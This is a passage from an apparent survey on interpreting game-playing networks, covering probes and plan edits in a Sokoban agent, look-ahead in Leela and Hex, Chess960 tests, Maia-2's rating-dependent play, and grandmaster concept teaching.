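| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
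| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because knowing whether a square holds a box, a wall or nothing does little to predict which way a box will leave it, while the activations for that square can already reflect the rest of the board. The 3×3 baseline scores about twice as high, and it might score higher still with a probe that could use simple cues, such as a box next to a target. But a much stronger decoder would not be a fair baseline, because it could learn to solve the level itself. More tellingly, the agent's probes gain much less from the surrounding squares than the baseline does, so most of what a linear probe can learn about a square's future is already in that square's activations.

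Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes with access to a layer's whole state, and 64 times as many weights, predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only somewhat better than probes on the raw board. The agent therefore seems to store its route as a map of the board rather than as a sequence of timed moves, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. They also tested labels that drop the direction and record only whether the agent will visit a square, or push a box off it. These were only slightly easier to predict, so the activations encode the direction too.

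In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar labels on hard levels, where pushing each box to the nearest target usually fails. Their label for the agent was the direction in which it would next leave a square. The probes scored 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, much further ahead than the seven plies Cruz probed in chess.

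### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the labels that the probes decoded became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks in all three layers. The board did not change during this time, so the improvement came from computation alone.

To find out what the extra computation does, they built levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a quick reward but seals the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps respectively to solve at least half the levels. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, the agent's planned route extends backwards from the far end, and the planned first push changes once the route reaches the entrance. This fits a plan that extends a few squares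 per tick, but any computation that passes information between neighbouring squares would also take longer for a longer corridor.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the box probe's score was 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% for other steps at the same point in a level. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to circle to gain time for computation when its plan is still poor, although the researchers acknowledge that a small fraction of circles are accidents.

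### Redirecting the agent

If the agent uses the map, writing a different route into it should make the agent follow that route. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. They added the probes' vectors to the activations on selected squares, as in the Othello-GPT edits. They added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

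| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely between sets of vectors. A strong disturbance along the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. Part of the real vectors' effect may have the same cause, since the success rate falls when the researchers leave out the "never" edits, especially for the agent's own path.

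A second experiment is better evidence against this objection, because disturbing a network rarely makes it play well. Bush and colleagues tested the agent on 200 levels with corridor traps, none of which it solves without thinking steps. Adding a single direction, such as the one representing "the agent will step into the corridor", let it solve levels it would otherwise fail. On layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's route did no better than adding random vectors. Editing the box's route worked much better on layer 3. The researchers suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its own path and a box's route around layer 2 and updates the box's route afterwards.

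Success is harder to achieve on ordinary levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time on hard levels and counted how often the next action changed as intended. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

where h is the activation and p the probe's vector. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. Otherwise the new score is exactly α, since p·p / ‖p‖² = 1.

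The box edits worked 49.3% of the time on average and the agent edits only 7.1%. Many edits failed because they called for a bad push, such as one that would leave a box stuck against a wall. When an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. After the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The other squares still held the old route, so changing one square made the map inconsistent.

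Differences between the experiments may explain why the rate for the agent's path is lower than the 90% to 99% in Bush and colleagues' levels. Those levels had two clear routes, and the edits covered many squares and continued for many steps. Together, the two experiments suggest that the box route is the main plan and that the agent's path mostly follows from it.

### The channels that store the route

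Probes show that a layer contains the map but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the map in individual channels of the agent from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 and found 20 that mark squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction. Ten more do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 "path channels". The other 37 include channels for targets and for the next action, while 21 of them have no clear meaning.

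They then erased the information that selected channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on the stored plan and doesn't simply rebuild it at each step.

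Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover pushes 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' box label would miss the second push because it records only the next push from each square.

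Editing box channels changed the action as intended 86.3% of the time, and editing agent channels did so 53.2% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had mixed path channels with channels that merely correlate with the plan. The comparison supports this for the agent's path, where the best probe result was 20.7%. For boxes, the improvement over the probe result of 82.5% is too small to be strong evidence, especially since the test positions differed.

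### Extending a path by hand

Like AlphaZero's network, the agent passes information between neighbouring squares through convolutional filters (kernels). Some kernels carry the "push right" signal one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Others carry it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels connect one direction to another, which allows turns. These patterns encode part of the game's rules, because a box pushed right moves one square to the right.

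The small level above shows how the kernels work together if each update extends a route by one square. The real network has several channels for each direction and uses graded values, but the order of events is similar.

| Update | "Push right" active on | "Push down" active on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,2) | (3,5) |
| 1 | (2,2), (2,3) | (3,5), (2,5) |
| 2 | (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (3,5), (2,5) |

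At the start, the board activates "push right" on the box's square and "push down" on the square above the target. In the first update, the forward kernel extends the first route to (2,3), and the backward kernel extends the second to (2,5). In the second update, the forward kernel reaches (2,4). A backward turning kernel also activates "push right" there, because a box must be pushed right from (2,4) to reach (2,5). The two routes now meet, and the active squares match the box labels exactly. Working forwards from the box alone would have taken four updates.

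The straight kernels would also extend "push right" to (2,5) and "push down" to (1,5). Neither push is possible, since a wall lies to the right of (2,5) and the agent has nowhere to stand above (1,5). In the real network, walls and targets contribute negative values that stop such extensions.

### Removing a path that fails

Sometimes a route grows for several squares before it reaches a dead end. The wall then supplies a negative value, and the kernels that extend routes carry it back along the route. Suppose a route has three squares with activation 1 and ends at a wall with a fixed value of −1. In each update, let every square take the average of its own value and that of the next square towards the wall:

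| Update | Square at the junction | Middle square | Square before the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.875 |

Suppose another route leaves the junction in a different direction with a strength of 0.5. After the fourth update, this route is the stronger of the two. In the network, short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the stronger route removes the weaker one. The averaging rule is a simplification, but it shows how a dead end can change a choice several squares away without a separate backtracking procedure.

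Taufeeque and colleagues observed this process on a 20×20 level, where a route growing back from the target took the wrong branch, hit a wall and faded. When they made the negative value at the wall positive, the route stayed and the network planned a path through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases where a planned square had suddenly lost activation next to a negative one. Removing the negative sign prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels. In short-term channels, suppression between directions also produces negative values.

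The account also implies a way to improve the agent. On grids much larger than those in training, the activation fades before a route is complete. Multiplying the kernels that update the layers' state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas it had failed beyond 15×15. The paper is inconsistent about which factor works on larger grids. According to the main text, the agent solved a 40×40 level with a factor of 1.4. The appendix gives the factor as 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

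Four other agents trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels. The account doesn't yet explain what determines when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its route for no apparent reason.

### Whether this counts as search

Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that works from boxes and targets at once and evaluates its plans. Their evidence is mostly examples, such as a decoded route that changes after the researchers add a wall across it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the benefit from thinking steps did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm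 had to examine.

The 2025 results give firmer evidence on the disagreement. In a level with two equally good routes, both are active at first and one then suppresses the other, so the network does hold competing plans. But a plan's strength is a poor measure of its value. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two. The agent normally prefers short routes because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths. It builds, tests and discards candidate routes, as a search does, but its choice between them depends partly on which connects first.

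### What the map adds to the chess evidence

A concept vector gives one number for a whole position. It might measure how strongly "move the box around the wall" is present, but it wouldn't give the route. The square labels show where each push happens and in which direction, and a researcher can change one step and check whether the others adjust. The probe needs only five directions in activation space to describe a huge number of plans, because it reuses them on every square.

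The map doesn't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes, and it can't represent an idea that takes a different form in each position. For example, a vector fitted to many lines of chess might capture what several sacrifices have in common, while a map would show only where the pieces go in each one.

In chess, Jenner and colleagues damaged the information that Leela stores on a later move's square. The Sokoban researchers could also insert a new plan, which the agent then carried out to the end of the level. They identified the weights that extend a route, while the closest equivalent in chess is a set of attention heads whose role varies with the type of puzzle. The Sokoban evidence for planning is therefore stronger, but it comes from a game where pieces move one square at a time and every plan ends on a marked target.

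### What depends on having no opponent

The labels depend most directly on Sokoban having no opponent. In chess, a record of the next move from each square would include the opponent's choices. If the opponent replied unexpectedly, the policy might abandon a plan that the probe had read correctly from its activations, and the probe would be scored as wrong. Labels from a principal variation avoid this, but they describe what a search recommends rather than what the policy would have done.

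A single map is also enough only because a Sokoban plan is a single path. A chess plan needs an answer to each plausible reply, and two replies may require the same piece to move in different directions, which one label per square can't represent. A plan to prevent an opponent's move would be almost invisible on the map, because the square of the prevented move would be labelled "never".

Working backwards from a goal is also harder with an opponent. A box route needs only one push that leads to each square, whereas a forced win has to work against every reply. The kernels described here extend and cancel individual routes, but they don't check whether a route works against every reply.

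Other parts of the method should carry over. Leela keeps separate numbers for each square, so a researcher could probe each square separately, and could still edit a planned move to see whether the policy changes. Watching a plan form over extra ticks depends on the recurrent design, not on the absence of an opponent. To make the labels comparable, a researcher could have the chess policy play against a fixed opponent that always gives the same reply in the same position. The future would then depend only on the policy's own moves, as it does in Sokoban. The policy would still have to predict those replies for its plans to match the recorded moves.

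## Checking whether a detected concept governs the move

Changing a planned move inside a network can show that the policy uses the plan, but not that the plan decides the move. Suppose look-ahead adds 1.8 to a sacrifice's score and a preference for safe moves then subtracts 2.5. Removing the look-ahead makes the sacrifice less likely, which correctly shows that the policy uses look-ahead. But the policy plays a quieter move with or without it.

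In a behavioural test, the researcher builds a position where the right move depends on the concept and checks whether the network plays it. The test needs no access to the activations, but it can't show how the network found the move, so it works best alongside probes and interventions.

### Forced positions in Hex

Lovering and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests on an AlphaZero-style agent for 9×9 Hex. They took nine concepts from guides for human players. Seven favour the side that has them: the bridge, three larger templates that join stones in the middle of the board, templates that join a stone to an edge, and two ladder patterns. In a Hex ladder, the attacker pushes along an edge and the defender blocks each step. The attacker breaks through if one of their stones already lies in the ladder's path (an escape) and fails if the defender has a blocking pattern called a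 bottleneck. The other two concepts, dead cells and captured cells, are cells where neither side should play. A captured cell effectively belongs to one side, which can answer any intrusion with a move that makes the intruding stone useless.

For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. They placed the template at different points on an empty board and added random enemy stones. The boards without the concept were similar, except that the template's stones were scattered. These boards test the long-term version of each concept. For the short-term version, the researchers also connected the template to the player's edges, so that using it wins the game.

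They trained a linear probe on each layer. As a control, they moved every cell to a random new place, using a consistent rearrangement, ran the network on these shuffled boards and trained new probes on the results. They then reported

selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

The control suits this network because its first layer connects every neuron to every cell, so the design contains no information about which cells are neighbours. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well on the original and shuffled boards, since it could rearrange its weights. A probe on an untrained network would also do equally well on both, on average. Positive selectivity therefore has to come from training, though not necessarily from learning the concept, since the network may process shuffled boards badly just because they are unfamiliar.

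Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. Probes found ladder patterns easily, but selectivity for them was low, perhaps because ladders occur only along the edges and have few possible arrangements.

Short-term concepts were easiest to read in the final layers and long-term ones in the middle layers, and smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts either need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or appear near the output because they directly affect the choice of move. Connecting a template to both edges also gives that player a won game, and scattering the template's stones usually breaks the connection. A probe for the short-term bridge could therefore be detecting that the player is winning, which the value output needs anyway, rather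 than the bridge itself. Testing the probe on boards won through a different template would distinguish these two explanations.

The researchers generated 100 positions per concept for the behavioural tests. They connected the template to the attacker's edges and the defender's stones to the same region, so that a single wrong reply loses. In the bridge test, White plays in one of the two empty cells and Black has to fill the other. The agent passes if it goes on to win. For dead and captured cells, it passes if it never fills one while playing the rest of the game against itself.

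The positions have to be forced because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position, Black could win immediately, but the search usually chose a move that formed another bridge and won a turn later. From another winning position, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 games. When Lovering and colleagues left out the defender's connections, the pass rate fell because the agent often took a longer route to victory. If the agent ignores a bridge in an unforced position, that is not evidence that the network fails to recognise it.

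By the end of training, the agent used all seven helpful concepts to win. But in 25% of the tests with dead or captured cells, it played moves that could not affect the result. Probes also detected these two concepts less well than the others. Since a wasted move does not change the result of a game that is already won, training does little to make the network represent or avoid such cells.

The agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training. It improved earlier with search than with the policy alone, and its behaviour improved before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the concepts first emerge through search and that the network learns them later. But an agent with search can pass a test that has a forced move by trying the replies, so a claim about the policy needs a test without search.

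Lovering and colleagues state that their study doesn't establish a causal link between what the probes detect and how the agent plays. They didn't check whether the agent misplays a bridge on the boards where the probe misses it, and they changed nothing inside the network. In every forced position, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that had only learned to interrupt such chains might pass many of the tests. The pass rates differ somewhat between concepts, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

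Lovering and colleagues treat a network's failure on a simple forced test as good evidence that it does not represent the concept. Experiments on Leela show that this inference can be wrong.

### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to read a complete set of move probabilities from every layer of Leela's policy. They adapted it to Leela's design by turning off the later layers while keeping the steps that rescale the activations. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 at the final output. But in some puzzles, the correct move is the top choice in a middle layer and later drops from first place. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

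They collected 8,648 such puzzles from Lichess, using filters similar to those in the original look-ahead experiments. The correct first move had to be the network's top choice at some layer but not at the output. The full network also had to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can play the rest of the line. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's final choice is a quiet move. Nearly half end in checkmate.

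The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As before, patching the third ply's square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Probes identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one puzzle, the correct move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0% when the researchers removed the single attention weight that carries information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square. Look-ahead therefore supported the sacrifice, but too weakly for the policy to play it.

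Newer controls give a rough idea of how often the middle layers' solutions depend on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and where the correct move was still on top just before the last layer. They then cut connections and recorded how often the move lost first place there:

| Connection removed | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
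| Third ply's square to first ply's square, head L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in that head | 9.8% |
| The strongest other connection in that head | 5.8% |
| Third ply's square to first ply's square, heads L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The rate is higher when two heads are tested together, which shows that one partly backs up the other and that testing them singly underestimates look-ahead. The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. But simpler causes may explain some of the remaining cases. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves are captures, so a layer can favour the correct move simply because it is a capture. In one puzzle with a queen sacrifice on b1, the first layer gives the capture 62.9%, while the final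 output gives it 35.99%, just behind a pawn move with 36.12%.

To find what overrides the solutions, the researchers measured which moves each layer favours in terms of Stockfish's scores. Later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered against these preferences with

h′ = h + α·n·u

where h is the activation, n the typical length of activations in that layer, and u the direction of length 1 that most increases the chosen preference. They computed u from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. With α = −0.5 for the preference against opponent threats, applied just before the last layer, the policy solved 519 more of 10,000 general puzzles and lost 129 it had solved before. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random directions of the same length did much less.

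Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safe play override solutions found in the middle layers. The steering results support this, but the edit may do more than remove an override. With it, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to override. Because so many of the solutions are sacrifices, making Leela more aggressive would help with such puzzles whatever the middle layers had computed. Positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would test this. If the edited policy plays those sacrifices too, it has become more aggressive rather than better at using its look-ahead.

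When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy toward the solution. The failure therefore doesn't come from the training objective. A preference for safety that works in most games apparently carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

Finding a mechanism inside a network is good evidence about what will happen if someone removes it, but weaker evidence about which move the network will play. Predicting the move also requires knowing what else affects the move's score, and by how much. A wrong move doesn't show that the mechanism is missing. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but ran the causal tests on only one of them.

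### Shuffled starting positions

A policy may also rely on a concept in familiar positions but not in unfamiliar ones. Chess960 is a convenient test because it keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examines a transformer with 270 million weights and compares concept detection between standard chess and Chess960. The researchers used six themes from the Strategic Test Suite and had experts choose and label 40 Chess960 positions for each.

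They fitted sparse concept vectors, logistic regression and a small neural probe to standard positions, then tested them on the new ones. Accuracy fell in all 18 combinations of theme and method:

| Theme, using concept vectors | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
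| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper describes a drop of 10–20%, but its figures show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods, averaging about 7.6. The researchers conclude that the network depends on memorised patterns, but their figures suggest another explanation. Concept vectors trained directly on Chess960 averaged 72.0% there, while those transferred from standard chess averaged 73.9%. If the network simply encoded the themes along different directions in Chess960, fitting new vectors should have helped, although the small number of Chess960 positions may have limited those vectors. The new positions may also be harder to classify, since they come from different games and have different annotators.

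Accuracy was also highest in early layers and often fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers interpret this as a drift away from human concepts. However, they took the activations for the sparse vectors and logistic regression from the token used to score the network's chosen move. Near the output, that token may hold information about that move rather than the position's general theme. They didn't test whether the network plays worse where the probes fail, so the study supports claims about which concepts can be decoded from the activations, but not about which ones determine the move.

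Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, examined moves instead. They trained a similar network after removing positions that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens, and then tested it on positions it could not have seen:

| Positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's first choice |
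|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The low agreement on Chess960 starts is partly harmless, since many opening moves are about equally good. On the unusual puzzles, where a single move is clearly best, the network did almost as well as on ordinary ones. It made only four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles, all involving pinned pieces, out of 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board. One was a queen move that would have given checkmate if it hadn't exposed the network's own king.

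In full games, how much skill a network appears to lose in Chess960 depends on its opponents. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' network finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it also played humans, its ratings were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. Against bots, a smaller network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) was rated 2054 in standard blitz and 1539 in Chess960. These results fit a network that applies the rules broadly but adapts its strategy less well. Linking weaker play to weaker concepts would require measuring both in the same network on the same positions.

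### Weaker play with the same concepts

Maia-2 allows a cleaner comparison because, as with Maia-3, only the rating has to change. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and still plays that move at every rating above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

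The Maia-2 probes covered 172 concepts at each of 11 rating levels. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins, open files and possible captures. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied between ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest. The measured concepts therefore remain decodable when Maia-2 plays worse.

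Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. A convolutional network processes the board first, and the rating enters only afterwards, in the attention steps of two transformer layers. These layers copy their input forward, so a concept that was already readable stays readable unless a later step removes or obscures it. Running the same probes on the convolutional network's output would show how much of the 96% was already there.

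Jiao and colleagues next asked whether the weak player's activations contain enough information to choose better moves. They retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, to produce the best move. In the lowest rating band, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training on activations from the highest rating alone still gave 80.0%. Output layers trained for one concept did poorly on positions about other concepts, so the researchers conclude that the retraining had not simply improved play in general.

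Part of this gain may come from how the researchers chose the positions. They kept a position for a concept only if the best move acted on that concept and the weak player's move did not. If the concept is "the opponent's piece on e5 lacks enough defenders", the best move will typically capture on e5. A retrained output layer could gain a lot by favouring captures on e5, and it would do badly on other concepts, as the researchers found. It would still have to choose the right piece to capture with, so the activations must supply some information. Testing the layer on positions where capturing on e5 is possible but wrong would show how much information they supply.

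The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder and strengthened the features most closely associated with each concept. This raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features, while the probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses the concepts, not whether it represents them, but they leave open whether the rating also affects play in other ways.

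All 172 labels, including those for forks, come from the current board without search. The study therefore does not show whether Maia-2 still represents a winning continuation when it imitates a player who misses that continuation. Repeating the patching experiments at several ratings would test this directly.

### A procedure for each kind

A full check tests behaviour, intervenes on the network and moves to unfamiliar positions, ideally with the same set of positions as the starting point for all three. The tests differ for the two kinds of concept:

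| Check | Board-state feature | Multi-move pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Pairs where changing the feature changes which moves are legal or clearly best | Forced pairs with the same geometry and opposite outcomes, played out against the best defence |
| Intervention | Add or remove the feature's direction, and compare the moves it should affect with those it should not | Patch a later ply's square or cut its path to the first move, and compare with other squares and paths |
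| Out-of-distribution check | Shuffled boards, Chess960 positions or unusual sets of pieces, labelled by the same rule | The same tactic with different pieces or surroundings, labelled by a new search |

Pins are a good first test of board-state features because the rules determine which moves a pin forbids. If a piece is pinned to its king along a diagonal, it can't legally move off that diagonal. Removing the pin from the network's activations should therefore raise the scores of those illegal moves, as the Othello-GPT edits did for moves that became legal on the altered board. The researcher needs the policy's raw scores, since many chess programs remove illegal moves before calculating probabilities. Open files are harder to test because a rook move to an open file is often only one of several good moves. The researcher should use an engine to find positions where the alternatives are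 much worse.

The fork on c7 shows how a behavioural test can go wrong. With Black's bishop on a5, the fork fails, but White is losing anyway, so training does little to discourage it. Adding enough white pawns away from the fork to level the position would make the mistake hurt White's chances. In the later pair with Black's bishop on e5, the fork works when White's rook is on e1, but the rook can also capture the bishop, so a policy that plays Rxe5+ hasn't made a mistake. These positions can be used to compare activations, but they need changes before they can test the choice of move.

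For a sound fork, the researcher should run the policy without search and continue the line after each legal reply to Nc7+. If the policy plays Nc7+ but then fails to take the rook, it may have learned to give knight checks high probability. After intervening on a8, the researcher should report the change in log odds, which measures whether the policy uses the information, and the share of positions where the top move changes, which measures how often that information decides the move.

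The checks will sometimes disagree:

| Concept decodable | Intervention lowers the right move's odds | Policy plays the right move | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The policy uses another route or does not need the concept | Cut several routes together |
| Yes | Yes | No | Something outweighs the concept | Read the move scores at each layer and steer against the competing preference |
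| Yes | No | No | The policy carries the information without using it, or the move does not matter | Use a forced position, then retrain the output layer |
| No | Not tested | Yes | The label or probe is wrong, or a simpler rule finds the move | Change the label and add positions where the simpler rule fails |

Out-of-distribution results need the same care. If a board-state probe fails on unfamiliar positions while the policy still plays correctly, the probe probably relied on something that usually accompanies the feature. If the probe still works but the policy fails, the problem is more likely in how the policy uses the feature, provided the probe beats its baseline on the new positions. For a multi-move pattern, the researcher should first run a new search, because moving one distant piece can refute the tactic and make the original move wrong. If the search confirms the label and patching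 still shows an effect, but the policy plays another move, the case resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles. If the patching effect also disappears, the network's look-ahead may not extend to those positions.

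## Explaining a detected concept to people

Once researchers know that a policy uses a direction in its activations, they still have to explain that direction to someone who plays the game. The direction is a list of thousands of numbers, which is no use to a player. Researchers can offer a rule that code can check, a set of example positions, a list of related concepts that players already know, or a description in words. The best choice depends largely on whether the concept describes a position or a sequence of moves.

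A rule and a few examples are usually enough to explain a board-state feature. A player who reads "no pawns on the d-file" can recognise the concept on any board, and the rule's precision and recall measure how closely the network's feature follows it. The best examples are pairs, such as the same position with and without a pawn on d4.

A simple rule can't describe a multi-move pattern, so the explanation has to include the sequence of moves and the alternative it beats. In an example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, but AlphaZero plays Qc1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. Qc1 looks like a retreat until the player sees where the pieces are going and learns that only this plan keeps White's advantage.

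### Prototypes, links and words

Prototypes suit multi-move patterns because nobody has to name the pattern first. The researcher shows the player several positions that the concept vector picks out, each with AlphaZero's line, and the player works out what they have in common. But several patterns may fit the same positions. For example, if every prototype has a quiet first move, the player may learn only to prefer quiet moves. Adding near misses, where a similar move fails, would help rule out the wrong patterns.

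Linking an unfamiliar concept to familiar ones can help people understand it. Schut and colleagues fitted a graph that connects the concepts they discovered to Stockfish's concepts and to strategic themes. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One discovered concept has a positive link to "space", which makes sense because White gives up a pawn to gain space in one of the concept's prototypes. But two concepts could also occur together just because both are common in crowded middlegames.

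A researcher can check how much the links leave out by writing the vector v as a weighted sum of known concept vectors kᵢ plus a remainder r:

v = Σ wᵢkᵢ + r

If r alone ranks new pairs of lines as well as v does, the known concepts don't capture what matters. Links should work best for concepts close to ones that players have already named. McGrath and colleagues found such concepts without labels by splitting AlphaZero's activations into factors, several of which people could interpret.

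A verbal description is the easiest kind of explanation to read but the hardest to check. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and prophylactic goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description fits many good chess moves, and they acknowledge that it may miss part of the concept. One could test the description by giving it to a strong player who has not seen the concept's prototypes and asking the player to pick them out from other puzzles of similar difficulty.

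### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested prototypes on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. The players first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never labelled the concepts.

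| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 journal version. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal version changes the count to 7 of 15, which implies an improvement of about 9 percentage points, but it still reports 6%.

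One of the concepts a grandmaster seems to have learned includes the queen move Qd2, mentioned earlier as an example of prophylaxis. In another puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster chose the natural developing move 9.Be3, while AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black can then attack the bishop with the pawn move h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. White has used an extra move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the area around Black's king.

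That weakness matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses nine points and gains six. White is still better if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't. This comparison explains 9.Bg5 better than the general idea of "provoking a weakness", because it identifies the one difference the sacrifice depends on.

In the Qd2 puzzle, AlphaZero's line continues with 26.b4, a pawn sacrifice close to White's king on b1. The grandmaster missed the idea at first and, after seeing the line, called b4 "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before training and two afterwards.

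A concept whose solutions include the pawn moves g4 and 18.a4 had no such success. Across the study, scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues mention differences in puzzle difficulty, concepts that are hard to teach, and overthinking as possible influences on the scores.

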